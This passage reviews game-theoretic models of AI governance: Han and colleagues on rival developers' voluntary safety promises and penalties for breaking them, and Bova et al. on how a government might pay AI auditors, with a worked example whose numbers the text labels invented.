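Han and colleagues then let two rival developers promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If a developer breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

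When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to promise precautions come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, those that make the promise, keep it and punish cheats dominate instead. When the risk is high, developers take precautions without any promise. Punishing only broken promises generally leads to less carelessness in the middle range than punishing all carelessness, and it leaves low-risk projects alone. If punishing cheats burdens the punisher too much, some developers make the promise and break it.

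In the main version of the model, a developer gains no head start by refusing to make a promise, because rivals that would have kept their own promise then skip precautions too. Han and colleagues report similar safety results when those rivals take precautions even then.

All these results depend on assumed payoffs, which include only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, precautions would become worthwhile for society at a risk of 17% instead of 33%. Between those levels, the model's results would then support leaving developers alone when they should be careful.

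The model also assumes that everyone knows what the promise means and can see who broke it. In practice, companies write many of their own promises, and if they are penalized only for breaking them, they have a reason to promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that take their promises seriously are probably the most likely to follow that advice, so such a penalty could deter some careful companies from joining.

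### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. In the model, a good audit leaves the auditor 1 unit worse off than a bad one, which never catches anything. Developers can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

Paying every auditor the same amount doesn't help, because bad audits remain more profitable. Paying auditors mainly for catching careless developers can backfire, because a good auditor deters developers from being careless, finds nothing wrong and earns nothing. Bova et al. recommend paying all auditors except those found to have missed something they should have caught.

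Suppose the payment is 3 units and a good auditor keeps 2 after its extra costs (the payment and the discovery rates below are invented). If the government discovers half of the bad auditors' failures, a bad auditor earns 1.5 on average, which is less than a good one keeps. If the government discovers only a fifth, the bad auditor's average rises to 2.4, and bad audits pay better. The government therefore needs its own way of finding failures, as Bova et al. acknowledge.

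This conclusion also depends on assumed payoffs, and on developers being able to judge an audit's quality when the government can't. Audits are compulsory in the model, so it can't predict who would volunteer for one. The model also matches developers with auditors, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own. Bova et al. found that paying auditors this way helped less when the market had about ten developers instead of 50, and the accord has only six signatories.
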